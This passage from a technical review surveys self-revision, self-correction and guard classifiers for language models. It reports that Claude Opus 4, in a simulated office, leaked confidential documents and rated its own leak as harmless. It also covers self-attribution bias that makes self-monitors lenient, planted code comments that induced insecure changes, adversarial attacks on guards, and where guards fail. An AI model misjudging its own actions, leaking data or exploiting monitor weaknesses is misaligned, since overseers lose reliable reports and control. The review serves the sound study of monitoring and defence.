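where each $p$ is a prompt with worked examples. The model sees all earlier drafts and criticisms, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. In one example, a user says that they are interested in playing table tennis, and the draft replies that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The criticism points out that the draft contains no information about table tennis and shows little understanding of what the user needs. The rewrite mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

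Across seven tasks, revision improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. Specific criticism helped more than generic criticism. When reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. Most of the improvement came in the first rounds of revision.

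Self-revision barely improved accuracy in mathematics. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not change. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Accuracy rose by more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the models could fix some mistakes that they could not find themselves.

Part of the gain on other tasks may come from a weak first prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a task in which the model must write a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The criticism prompt described this requirement better than the first prompt did. With these original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% in a single call. Revising that answer,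 which took seven calls, lowered coverage to 75.1%.

### Better answers that are harder to check

Ren and colleagues also tested revision by having PaLM 2 criticise and rewrite each of its sampled answers to the TruthfulQA questions before scoring. The table compares results with and without this step for five of their eight scoring methods.

| Scoring method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration-AUC, original | Calibration-AUC, revised |
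|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2 | 54.8 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8 | 59.1 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Sample and Select with "None of the above" | 58.1 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1 | 66.3 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.1 | 64.5 | 75.3 | 72.7 |

Accuracy rose by six to eight points with every method. Ren and colleagues write that revision also improved calibration, but calibration-AUC fell with all eight methods. A three-point drop could be chance for any one method, and the eight results are not independent because they come from the same answers. A real fall is still plausible, because revision probably removes the mistakes that the model can recognise and leaves those that its confidence score is least likely to detect.

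Revising every answer before withholding the doubtful ones would still have improved results in this test. The selective-AUC of Sample and Eval rose from 58.2 to 61.8 because the higher accuracy outweighed the poorer ranking. But the benefits of revision and withholding overlap, so adding them together would overstate their combined effect.

### Rewinding during generation

Revision starts once the draft is complete. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had the model check its text while writing it and go back if the text was turning harmful. The method works as a search:

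1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The software picks one, and the model judges whether the resulting text is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The model answers twice with the option labels swapped, and the software averages the scores to reduce position bias.
3. The software records the score, adds possible next steps after this continuation and rewinds to the starting point.
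4. After enough rounds, it keeps the continuation that it visited most often and repeats the process from there.

In step 2, the software picks the continuation with the highest value of

$$v+c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is its average score so far, $p$ its probability according to the model, $n$ the number of visits to it and $N$ the number of visits to all the candidates. The constant $c$, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the search favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose that continuation A has a probability of 0.7, and that the model judged it harmful on the only visit so far. Continuation B has a probability of 0.3 and no visits. A now gets −1 + 2 × 0.7 × 1/2 = −0.3, and B gets 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The software tries B next, although the model would normally have been more likely to write A. Scores also carry over to continuations with similar meanings,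 which saves some visits.

With this method, LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model, gave harmless answers to 97% of a set of sensitive questions, up from 82%, as judged by GPT-4. Its answers were no less helpful. Generating 500 complete answers and having the model select the best one reached only 88%. Rewinding took about four times as long as ordinary generation.

The gains were smaller when the model was poor at identifying harmful text. LLaMA 7B did so with 52% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, and its share of harmless answers rose only from 64% to 69%. The 30B model's accuracy was 81%, and a later 70B model's was 98%. Luo, Han and colleagues (2024), in *SED*, tried to reduce the computation by looking ahead only where the next token is uncertain. But they considered the models' built-in ability to evaluate answers too weak and trained the models to improve it, so their method does change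 the weights.

### The dispute over self-correction

Huang and colleagues tested whether models can correct their own reasoning without outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
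|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Every model became less accurate after reviewing and revising its own answers. Other review prompts did not reverse the result for GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2. Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and an operator who already has those answers doesn't need the model. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

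A little arithmetic shows why the stopping rule matters so much. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

$$a(1-b)+(1-a)f$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $f/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so it would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Stopping at every correct answer sets $b$ to zero, and then revision cannot do any harm.

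*MatSciBench* (2025) found the same pattern in materials science questions. Across five models that do not reason at length before answering, revision spoiled 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the spoiled cases, the model had criticised a correct answer for a nonexistent problem. Revision did less damage on harder questions, where there were fewer correct answers to spoil.

This partly reconciles the results of Huang and colleagues with those of Ren and colleagues, whose model started at 59% and therefore needed a ratio of only about 1.4. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 started at 62% and still got much worse. The kind of task probably matters too. A model that has repeated a popular misconception may notice the mistake on a second look, but checking a calculation can be as hard as doing it.

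Methods that use extra model calls should also be compared with other uses of the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared debate between copies of a model with voting, where the copies answer separately and the most common answer is chosen. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K and voting reached 88.2%.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before answering, and developers usually train them by rewarding correct results. In this reasoning they often reconsider and recheck earlier steps, so it seemed possible that they had learned to correct themselves.

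Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They identified every candidate answer in the working and compared the first with the final answer. Over 90% of the passages after the first candidate only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

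Rechecking slightly improved accuracy in these tests, whereas in 2023 it made older models less accurate. But most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from getting the first answer right. Kang and colleagues confirmed this by training two ordinary models on worked solutions that contained different amounts of rechecking. More rechecking in the training data raised final accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the first answers were better.

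*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even less benefit. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Asking for one more explicit revision may sometimes help. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), this raised Phi-4-reasoning's score on a test of causal reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3%, but the difference is not statistically established. The remaining errors may also become harder to fix as models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper.

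Results are better when checking is a separate, repeated step. The system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by having a verifier list the faults in each proof and the model revise it. The system accepted a proof only after it passed five checks. If a single check missed a flaw 30% of the time and the checks were independent, all five would miss it only about 0.2% of the time, but in practice the checks are likely to miss some of the same flaws. Repeated checking also rejects more sound proofs. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of sound proofs on each check would pass a sound one five times in a row only 59% of the time.

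### Self-attribution bias

Many coding agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, review their own changes before anyone else sees them. The simplest method is to ask the agent, in the same conversation where it did the work, whether the work is safe or correct. This takes little extra computation because the system can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. However, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that asking in the same conversation makes the model more lenient.

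Khullar and colleagues compared three formats. In the baseline, the model rates an action from 0 to 10 after seeing it in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the same action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within one response. They report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The bias appeared in all of them, though not in every task.

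Running tests on code gives a precise measure of whether it works. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 write and rate solutions to real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong solutions would be common. Its ratings separated working from failing code with an AUC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance of ranking a failing solution above a working one therefore rose from about 1% in the baseline to 11% in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for failing code than for working code, so moving the threshold cannot fully correct the problem.

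The effect can be larger when the question is about safety. In one task, the researchers planted comments in the code that led the models to write insecure changes. In one self-attributed setting, the models were five times as likely to approve such a change as in the baseline. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

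Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of its code. The bias showed no consistent trend, though in some cases it weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest that long reasoning may make the conversation less like one in which the model is rating its own work.

#### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually test a monitor by measuring its error rates on a fixed set of labelled examples, most of them written by people or other models. But the bias is strongest when a model rates an action it produced itself, and often disappears when another model's action is put in the same place in the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the AUC stayed at 0.99 even in formats that presented the code as Claude's own. On such a test, asking for the rating in a follow-up question looks as reliable as asking in a new conversation,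 so the developer would choose a threshold that suits an AUC of 0.99 and then use it on a monitor that performs worse. A realistic test has to let the model do the work first and then rate that same work.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the code in the user's message and stated that the model itself had written it, that another model had, or nothing at all. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. A statement about authorship therefore neither causes nor removes the bias, which depends on the action appearing in the conversation as something the model has already done and on the text really being the model's own. They compare this to people defending a decision because they made it, but leave open what mechanism inside the model is responsible.

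The experiments used short, fairly simple tasks, and only the test of code correctness had objective labels. An agent that works for hours builds up a much longer record of its own decisions, and the experiments don't show whether the bias would grow or shrink as a result.

### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Self-preference means that a model favours its own answer over others. Khullar and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that GPT-4 can recognise its own text and linking this ability to its preference for that text. Another study traced the preference to familiarity, because a model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, including its own. Self-preference can also be justified, since a stronger model's answers may be better. Self-attribution bias cannot be justified this way, because the model rates the same action in both cases.

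Starting a new conversation removes the signs that the model has already committed itself to the action, but it leaves the familiar wording in place. For example, *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving mathematical theorems, reports that the model tended to accept its own arguments when it wrote and checked a proof in the same session. In their earliest attempts, the developers used separate calls to the same model for writing and checking. The checker could not see the writer's reasoning, but it still often failed to find subtle flaws.

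The self-correction blind spot concerns what a model does about an error, not how it scores one. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

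If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they could do so when the user seemed to have made them.

Inserted errors exaggerate the problem, however, because many are errors the model would never have made, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share of their own errors they could have caught, but it is far below 64.5%.

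Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. More than half of the answers in the usual collections of examples contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or even negative. This fits with Kang and colleagues' findings if, before settling on an answer, reasoning models correct the mistakes they can recognise, leaving few to correct afterwards.

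### Making the check more reliable

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask the model about it there. This format had an AUC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' test of code correctness. It takes more computation, because the model has to read the material again, and it does not help with errors that come from a lack of knowledge.

Using a different model as the judge also avoids the bias, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 on GPT-5's code show, but the judge has to be accurate enough. In Phute and colleagues' test, Llama 2 flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's benign responses even with the better prompt, so GPT-3.5 would have been a much better judge of its own responses. Models from the same developer may also share preferences, which would make a second model from the same family less independent than it looks.

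An outside check, such as running a program's tests, provides feedback that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) had models prove that two programs do the same thing, while a separate verifier checked every step. The models produced correct proofs 56.4% of the time on their first attempt and 79.7% after revising with the verifier's error messages. Anthropic's Opus improved from 54.5% to 97.5%. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts, but the error messages also showed where a proof had failed, which Huang and colleagues' models were bad at identifying. Many supervisory goals have no such test. For example, a program can check that a bank's reply quotes the right interest rate, but not that the reply is tactful.

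Developers can also train models to judge their own output better. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained errors and corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof together tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore gave the highest reward for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. This encourages the model to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

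OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, by Joglekar and colleagues, applies training to honesty instead of mathematics and aims to produce a model that reports its own faults. Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods in which a model implicitly judges its own work, so the training has to overcome the leniency they measured. A fair test would need to use faults that the model has really committed.

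## Separate classifiers that screen prompts and responses

A separate classifier did not generate the text it checks, so self-attribution bias cannot affect it. It can be a hundred times smaller than the model it protects, so it takes little enough compute to run on every request, and a developer can retrain it without changing that model. But its classifications depend on the policy and examples its developer used, and it may be accurate on some sets of texts but not on others.

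### From a written policy to a blocked request

The developer first needs a policy that lists the kinds of unsafe content and draws a line within each, though where to draw it is often debatable. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out the policy for a classifier that Meta released that year. Under this policy, any reply to a user who expresses an intent to harm themselves is unsafe if it doesn't include links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". Another company might call the same reply safe, and a classifier trained on one company's labels would then make mistakes under the other's policy.

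Next, people or other models label examples according to the policy. Developers can also have a language model write the examples, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. A small classifier turns each text into a list of numbers $h$ and computes a score from it:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The score always lies between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one, training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the penalty

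$$-\left[\alpha\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

An unsafe text that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1α to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3α. Setting α above 1 penalises misses more heavily, which helps when unsafe examples are scarce. The operator then applies a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

Most studies of safety classifiers report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ (the true positive rate):

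$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is closer to whichever of precision and recall is lower. With a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%, it is about 53%, below their average of 60%. Like precision, it falls when harmful items are rare. The filter in the earlier example catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 97% if half of the requests are harmful, as in many test sets, but 16% if one in 1,000 is.

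### Training a small classifier on noise

Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, built the Adversarial Prompt Shield, a small classifier with 66 million parameters. It uses DistilBERT, a compact model that processes text but does not generate it. The classifier receives the message to be judged and the seven before it, each marked as the human's or the assistant's. Its training examples included labelled Wikipedia comments and conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies.

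Kim and colleagues wanted the classifier to withstand adversarial text, meaning strings that a program has optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. Such strings often look meaningless, and producing enough of them for training takes too much computation, so the researchers instead added random words, or a random mixture of words and punctuation, to copies of the training examples.

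They tested several versions on seven sets of texts, then repeated the test with ten random words added to every item. The table shows the average F1 in percent.

| Classifier | Original text | With ten random words |
|---|---|---|
| BAD, an older classifier with 311 million parameters | 72.3 | 39.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| Shield, trained without noise | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| Shield, trained with random words | 75.2 | 74.2 |
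| Shield, trained with 20 random words and punctuation marks | 75.0 | 73.3 |

On noisy test items, the older classifier's score fell by 32.7 points, while the score of the version trained with random words fell by only 1.0. But that version's training data also included a large set of red-teaming conversations that the older classifier's did not. A fairer comparison is with the version trained on the same conversations without noise, which lost 24.5 points. Compared with that version, training with random words lowered the score on ordinary test items by about 2 points and raised it on noisy ones by almost 22. The gain did not depend on using the same noise in training and testing, because the version trained with words and punctuation was nearly as robust.

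Kim and colleagues then put the classifiers in front of three open chat models and sent them harmful requests with optimised adversarial text. An attack succeeded if the classifier let the request through and the model did not refuse.

| Successful attacks | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 90.8% | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| BAD | 83.7% | 75.6% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.6% | 82.9% | 57.3% |
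| Shield, trained without noise | 67.0% | 51.7% | 43.5% |
| Shield, trained with 20 random words and punctuation marks | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.8% |

On Falcon, the best version cut the attack success rate by 60.7 percentage points, the figure given as "up to 60%" in the abstract. Relative to the starting rate, the reduction was 68%.

The result is strong for such a small model, but the test conditions were favourable. The adversarial text contained punctuation and was about as long as the noise used to train the best version, which also contained punctuation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance probably helped. The attacks also targeted only the chat models. An attacker who also optimised against the classifier might do better, as Brown and colleagues found when they attacked writer and judge together.

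Like Brown and colleagues, Kim and colleagues recognised refusals by their wording, using a list of 29 phrases such as "I'm sorry". When they read 100 of Vicuna's responses in full, they changed 27 of the labels, 11 from success to failure and 16 from failure to success. The errors largely cancelled out, so phrase matching would have understated the success rate in that sample by only about 5 points, but they may not cancel out for other models.

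Kim and colleagues did not measure false alarms on ordinary traffic or report a false positive rate. Most of their test sets contain safe items, so F1 reflects some false alarms, and the high scores on noisy text show that the noise-trained versions were not flagging all unusual text. But the attack tests contained only harmful requests, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored perfectly, as in Huang and Nonato de Paula's test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) avoids this problem by also testing guards, including one that blocked 99 of 100 harmful prompts, on harmless prompts.

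### Guard models that read the policy

In 2023 operators could send text to moderation services such as OpenAI's moderation API, Jigsaw's Perspective or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which returned scores for a fixed list of categories. Inan and colleagues objected that these services did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's answer, enforced only their own policies and did not let customers fine-tune them.

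Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its prompt contains the policy, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as a single token, then lists any policy categories violated. The probability of that token serves as the score, so an operator can still set a threshold.

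Meta's red team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses for training and testing. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". This trained the model to apply only the categories it was given.

On prompts labelled under Meta's policy, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's service was slightly ahead, at 0.856 against 0.847. Much of the difference on Meta's set may therefore arise because Llama Guard's training labels match the test labels. Llama Guard also adapted to the other policy without retraining. It scored 0.837 on OpenAI's set with Meta's categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples of each.

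Later guards used far more data. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards from Alibaba with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.19 million samples and meant for 119 languages. One variant scores each token while the protected model is still writing, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. In their work on guided decoding, Minbeom Kim and colleagues use such scores to influence which token comes next.

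In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presented two open models that instead reason about a policy the developer supplies with each request. The larger has about 120 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues' shield.

### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to explain what shares are but never to recommend particular ones. A guard with fixed categories such as violence and self-harm has no category for this, so the bank would have to collect labelled examples and train a new classifier. With a guard that follows policies supplied at run time, the bank could write the rule in a few sentences and change it the next day.

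Guards differ in how much control they give operators. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as part of its input but still classifies by its built-in categories. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets an operator choose the active categories and set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each request. This is more flexible, but the operator can only choose from categories the guard has learned.

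Following an arbitrary policy is harder. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts right, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the gpt-oss model OpenAI built it from.

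*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. A guard had to name every violated rule and no others. At the simplest level, each policy had about 16 separate rules. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level expressed the policy in invented concepts, so a guard could not rely on its training. Some guards can only judge one rule at a time, so the paper also tested that format, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already attached to each rule.

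| Exact matches | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

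Exact matching is a strict standard, because a guard that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 37% of the time. Language models also wrote and labelled the test material, and human experts agreed with just over 90% of the labels they reviewed, so some apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. Neither the strict standard nor the labelling explains why gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when rules began to interact. Its score rose to 42.3% when the researchers had already worked out which rules belonged together. An operator could do the same by splitting up a policy in advance, but checking 29 rules separately takes 29 calls for every conversation.

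OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads its policy at run time, and that reasoning takes too much time and computing power to apply to all content on a platform. For a similar internal model, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content it reviews, and sometimes runs the slower model after the user has seen the answer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that replaces written reasoning with internal representations to save time and computing power. In six of nine settings, this guard had a higher F1 than the reasoning guard used to train it.

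### Rankings that change with the test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) independently tested ten guards on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Five of the guards appear below.

| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% |
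| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 97.3% |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard look too permissive here but too strict in other tests. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models flagged harmless items far more often than they missed harmful ones. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 60% of harmless texts in a test based on California's rules for lawyers. The smallest ShieldGemma and several other products flagged none of them, but a filter that never flags anything would get the same result.

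The choice of harmless texts partly explains this, since everyday conversation is much easier to recognise as harmless than a discussion of legal misconduct. The instructions also affect accuracy. When Young tried seven prompt templates, the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point. Guards that follow a supplied policy also depend on its wording. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used its own annotation standards as the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard when comparing the two guards, and a different text could have changed gpt-oss-safeguard's score.

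Larger guard models do not reliably perform better than smaller ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters came within 1.4 F1 points of the best guard in its comparison, and that the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did substantially worse than several smaller models. In Young's test, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was more accurate overall than the 8-billion-parameter version, but it blocked 36% of harmless prompts, so few operators would prefer it. Small classifiers are still practical if their training examples suit the task.

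### Labels on which people disagree

A classifier cannot agree with every dataset's labels if the datasets follow different policies. The Qwen Team tested its 8-billion-parameter guard model on two public sets of prompts. Its F1 on Aegis, which uses a strict standard, was 91.4% when borderline prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0% when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's more permissive set, counting borderline prompts as safe instead of unsafe raised F1 from 68.8% to 81.3%.

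High overall agreement between judges can hide disagreement about which responses are harmful. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) had Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek label the same 400 responses. They agreed on 90.25%, but mostly on safe responses. Of the 75 responses that at least one judge called unsafe, both called only 36 unsafe. Both judges were automated, so the figures do not show which was right.

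Alibaba's Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe. The team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team labelled texts "controversial" where the pair disagreed. This gives operators a useful setting, but it picks out texts near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, which may differ from the texts people would disagree about.

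The setting also inflates the published averages, because the Qwen Team used the better mode for each test set. On English prompts, this gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average F1 of 90.0%, compared with 87.0% for PolyGuard. Using either mode alone for all test sets gives an average of about 86%. Operators can choose the right mode if they know which standard applies, but otherwise they should expect the lower figure.

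### Unfamiliar topics, languages and tasks

A classifier trained on harmful conversations may miss other forms of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a selected set of policy violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. It caught only 54% of instructions planted to misdirect AI agents that use software tools, with almost the same false positive rate (10%). The classifier had learned to detect categories of harmful content, which an instruction to misuse a tool may not contain.

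Newer versions have the same difficulty. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tested guards on records of agents at work. Llama Guard 4 detected 60% of the unsafe records from one kind of agent and 34% from another. Llama Guard 3 detected 40% and 10%, respectively.

Language can affect a classifier's performance even more than topic. On one multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic. Llama Guard's developers warned in 2023 that almost all of its training data was in English and that they could not guarantee its performance in other languages. To address this problem, the Qwen Team translated training examples into 15 more languages. In its strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard reached 92.1% in English, 88.4% in Arabic and an average of 83.9% across 30 less common languages. In its loose mode, it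 reached only 43.5% in Arabic, so the mode that suits English may not suit other languages.

Operators usually adapt a classifier to an unfamiliar topic by training it further. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and it matched an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of that data. Further training helps only after an operator has collected examples of the new problem.

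### Harm that depends on context

Whether a sentence is harmful can depend on the conversation around it. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard agreed with a GPT-5.2 judge on 98.3% of single exchanges but only 62.1% of longer conversations. Some of this gap comes from answers that partly comply with a harmful request, and counting these as unsafe raised agreement on long conversations to 77.9%. People also labelled 140 of the long conversations, and WildGuard agreed with them on 72.9%.

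Kim and colleagues offer only weak evidence that giving a classifier more of the conversation helps. Raising the number of turns from four to eight improved average F1 from 71.6% to 77.1%, but most of this gain came from one test set of single messages, which have no earlier turns to read. Without that set, the improvement was only about 1.3 points.

Guards also misread the context they are given. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched a keyword without checking who had made a statement or whether the speaker had rejected it. A guard could therefore flag a chatbot for making a false accusation when the chatbot had quoted the accusation to correct it. When a rule had an exception, models often applied the exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed other details that ruled it out. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's partial-match score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions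 and conditions and by 14.5 points on those with invented concepts, but made little difference on separate rules.

### Over-refusal

False alarms can make a guarded system much less useful. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that act in a physical environment. Without a guard, an agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. Llama Guard, checking text at the perception stage, wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks, and the agent completed 59.20%. EMBGuard, checking text at the planning stage, wrongly flagged 26.76%, and the agent completed only 45.15%.

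Classifiers can wrongly flag harmless prompts that are worded like unsafe ones. Developers try to prevent this by training on pairs of examples that look alike but have different labels. The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones such as "How to make a cake", so that its classifier would not learn to treat "how to make" as a sign that a prompt is unsafe.

Operators can also reduce the harm a false alarm does. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a request is flagged, the software should adjust the model's internal activations to make it more cautious instead of blocking the request. This adjustment can worsen answers to wrongly flagged requests, so they first trained the model to answer harmless requests well despite it. Their best version allowed 44% fewer successful attacks than the original Llama 2 chat model, and its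 helpfulness score fell by only 1.5%. However, the training changes the protected model's weights.

### Benchmark accuracy and accuracy in use

Public test sets overstate how well a guard will handle new requests. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public sets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new set had a larger share of harmful prompts (135 of the 145), but this does not explain the gap. Young's totals imply that the guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

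The cause is less certain. Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts, or similar ones, during training. Young also wrote the new prompts to be difficult, with less explicit signs of harm, and people might dispute some of the labels. All the guards did worse on the new set. Two answered prompts instead of classifying them, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their outputs.

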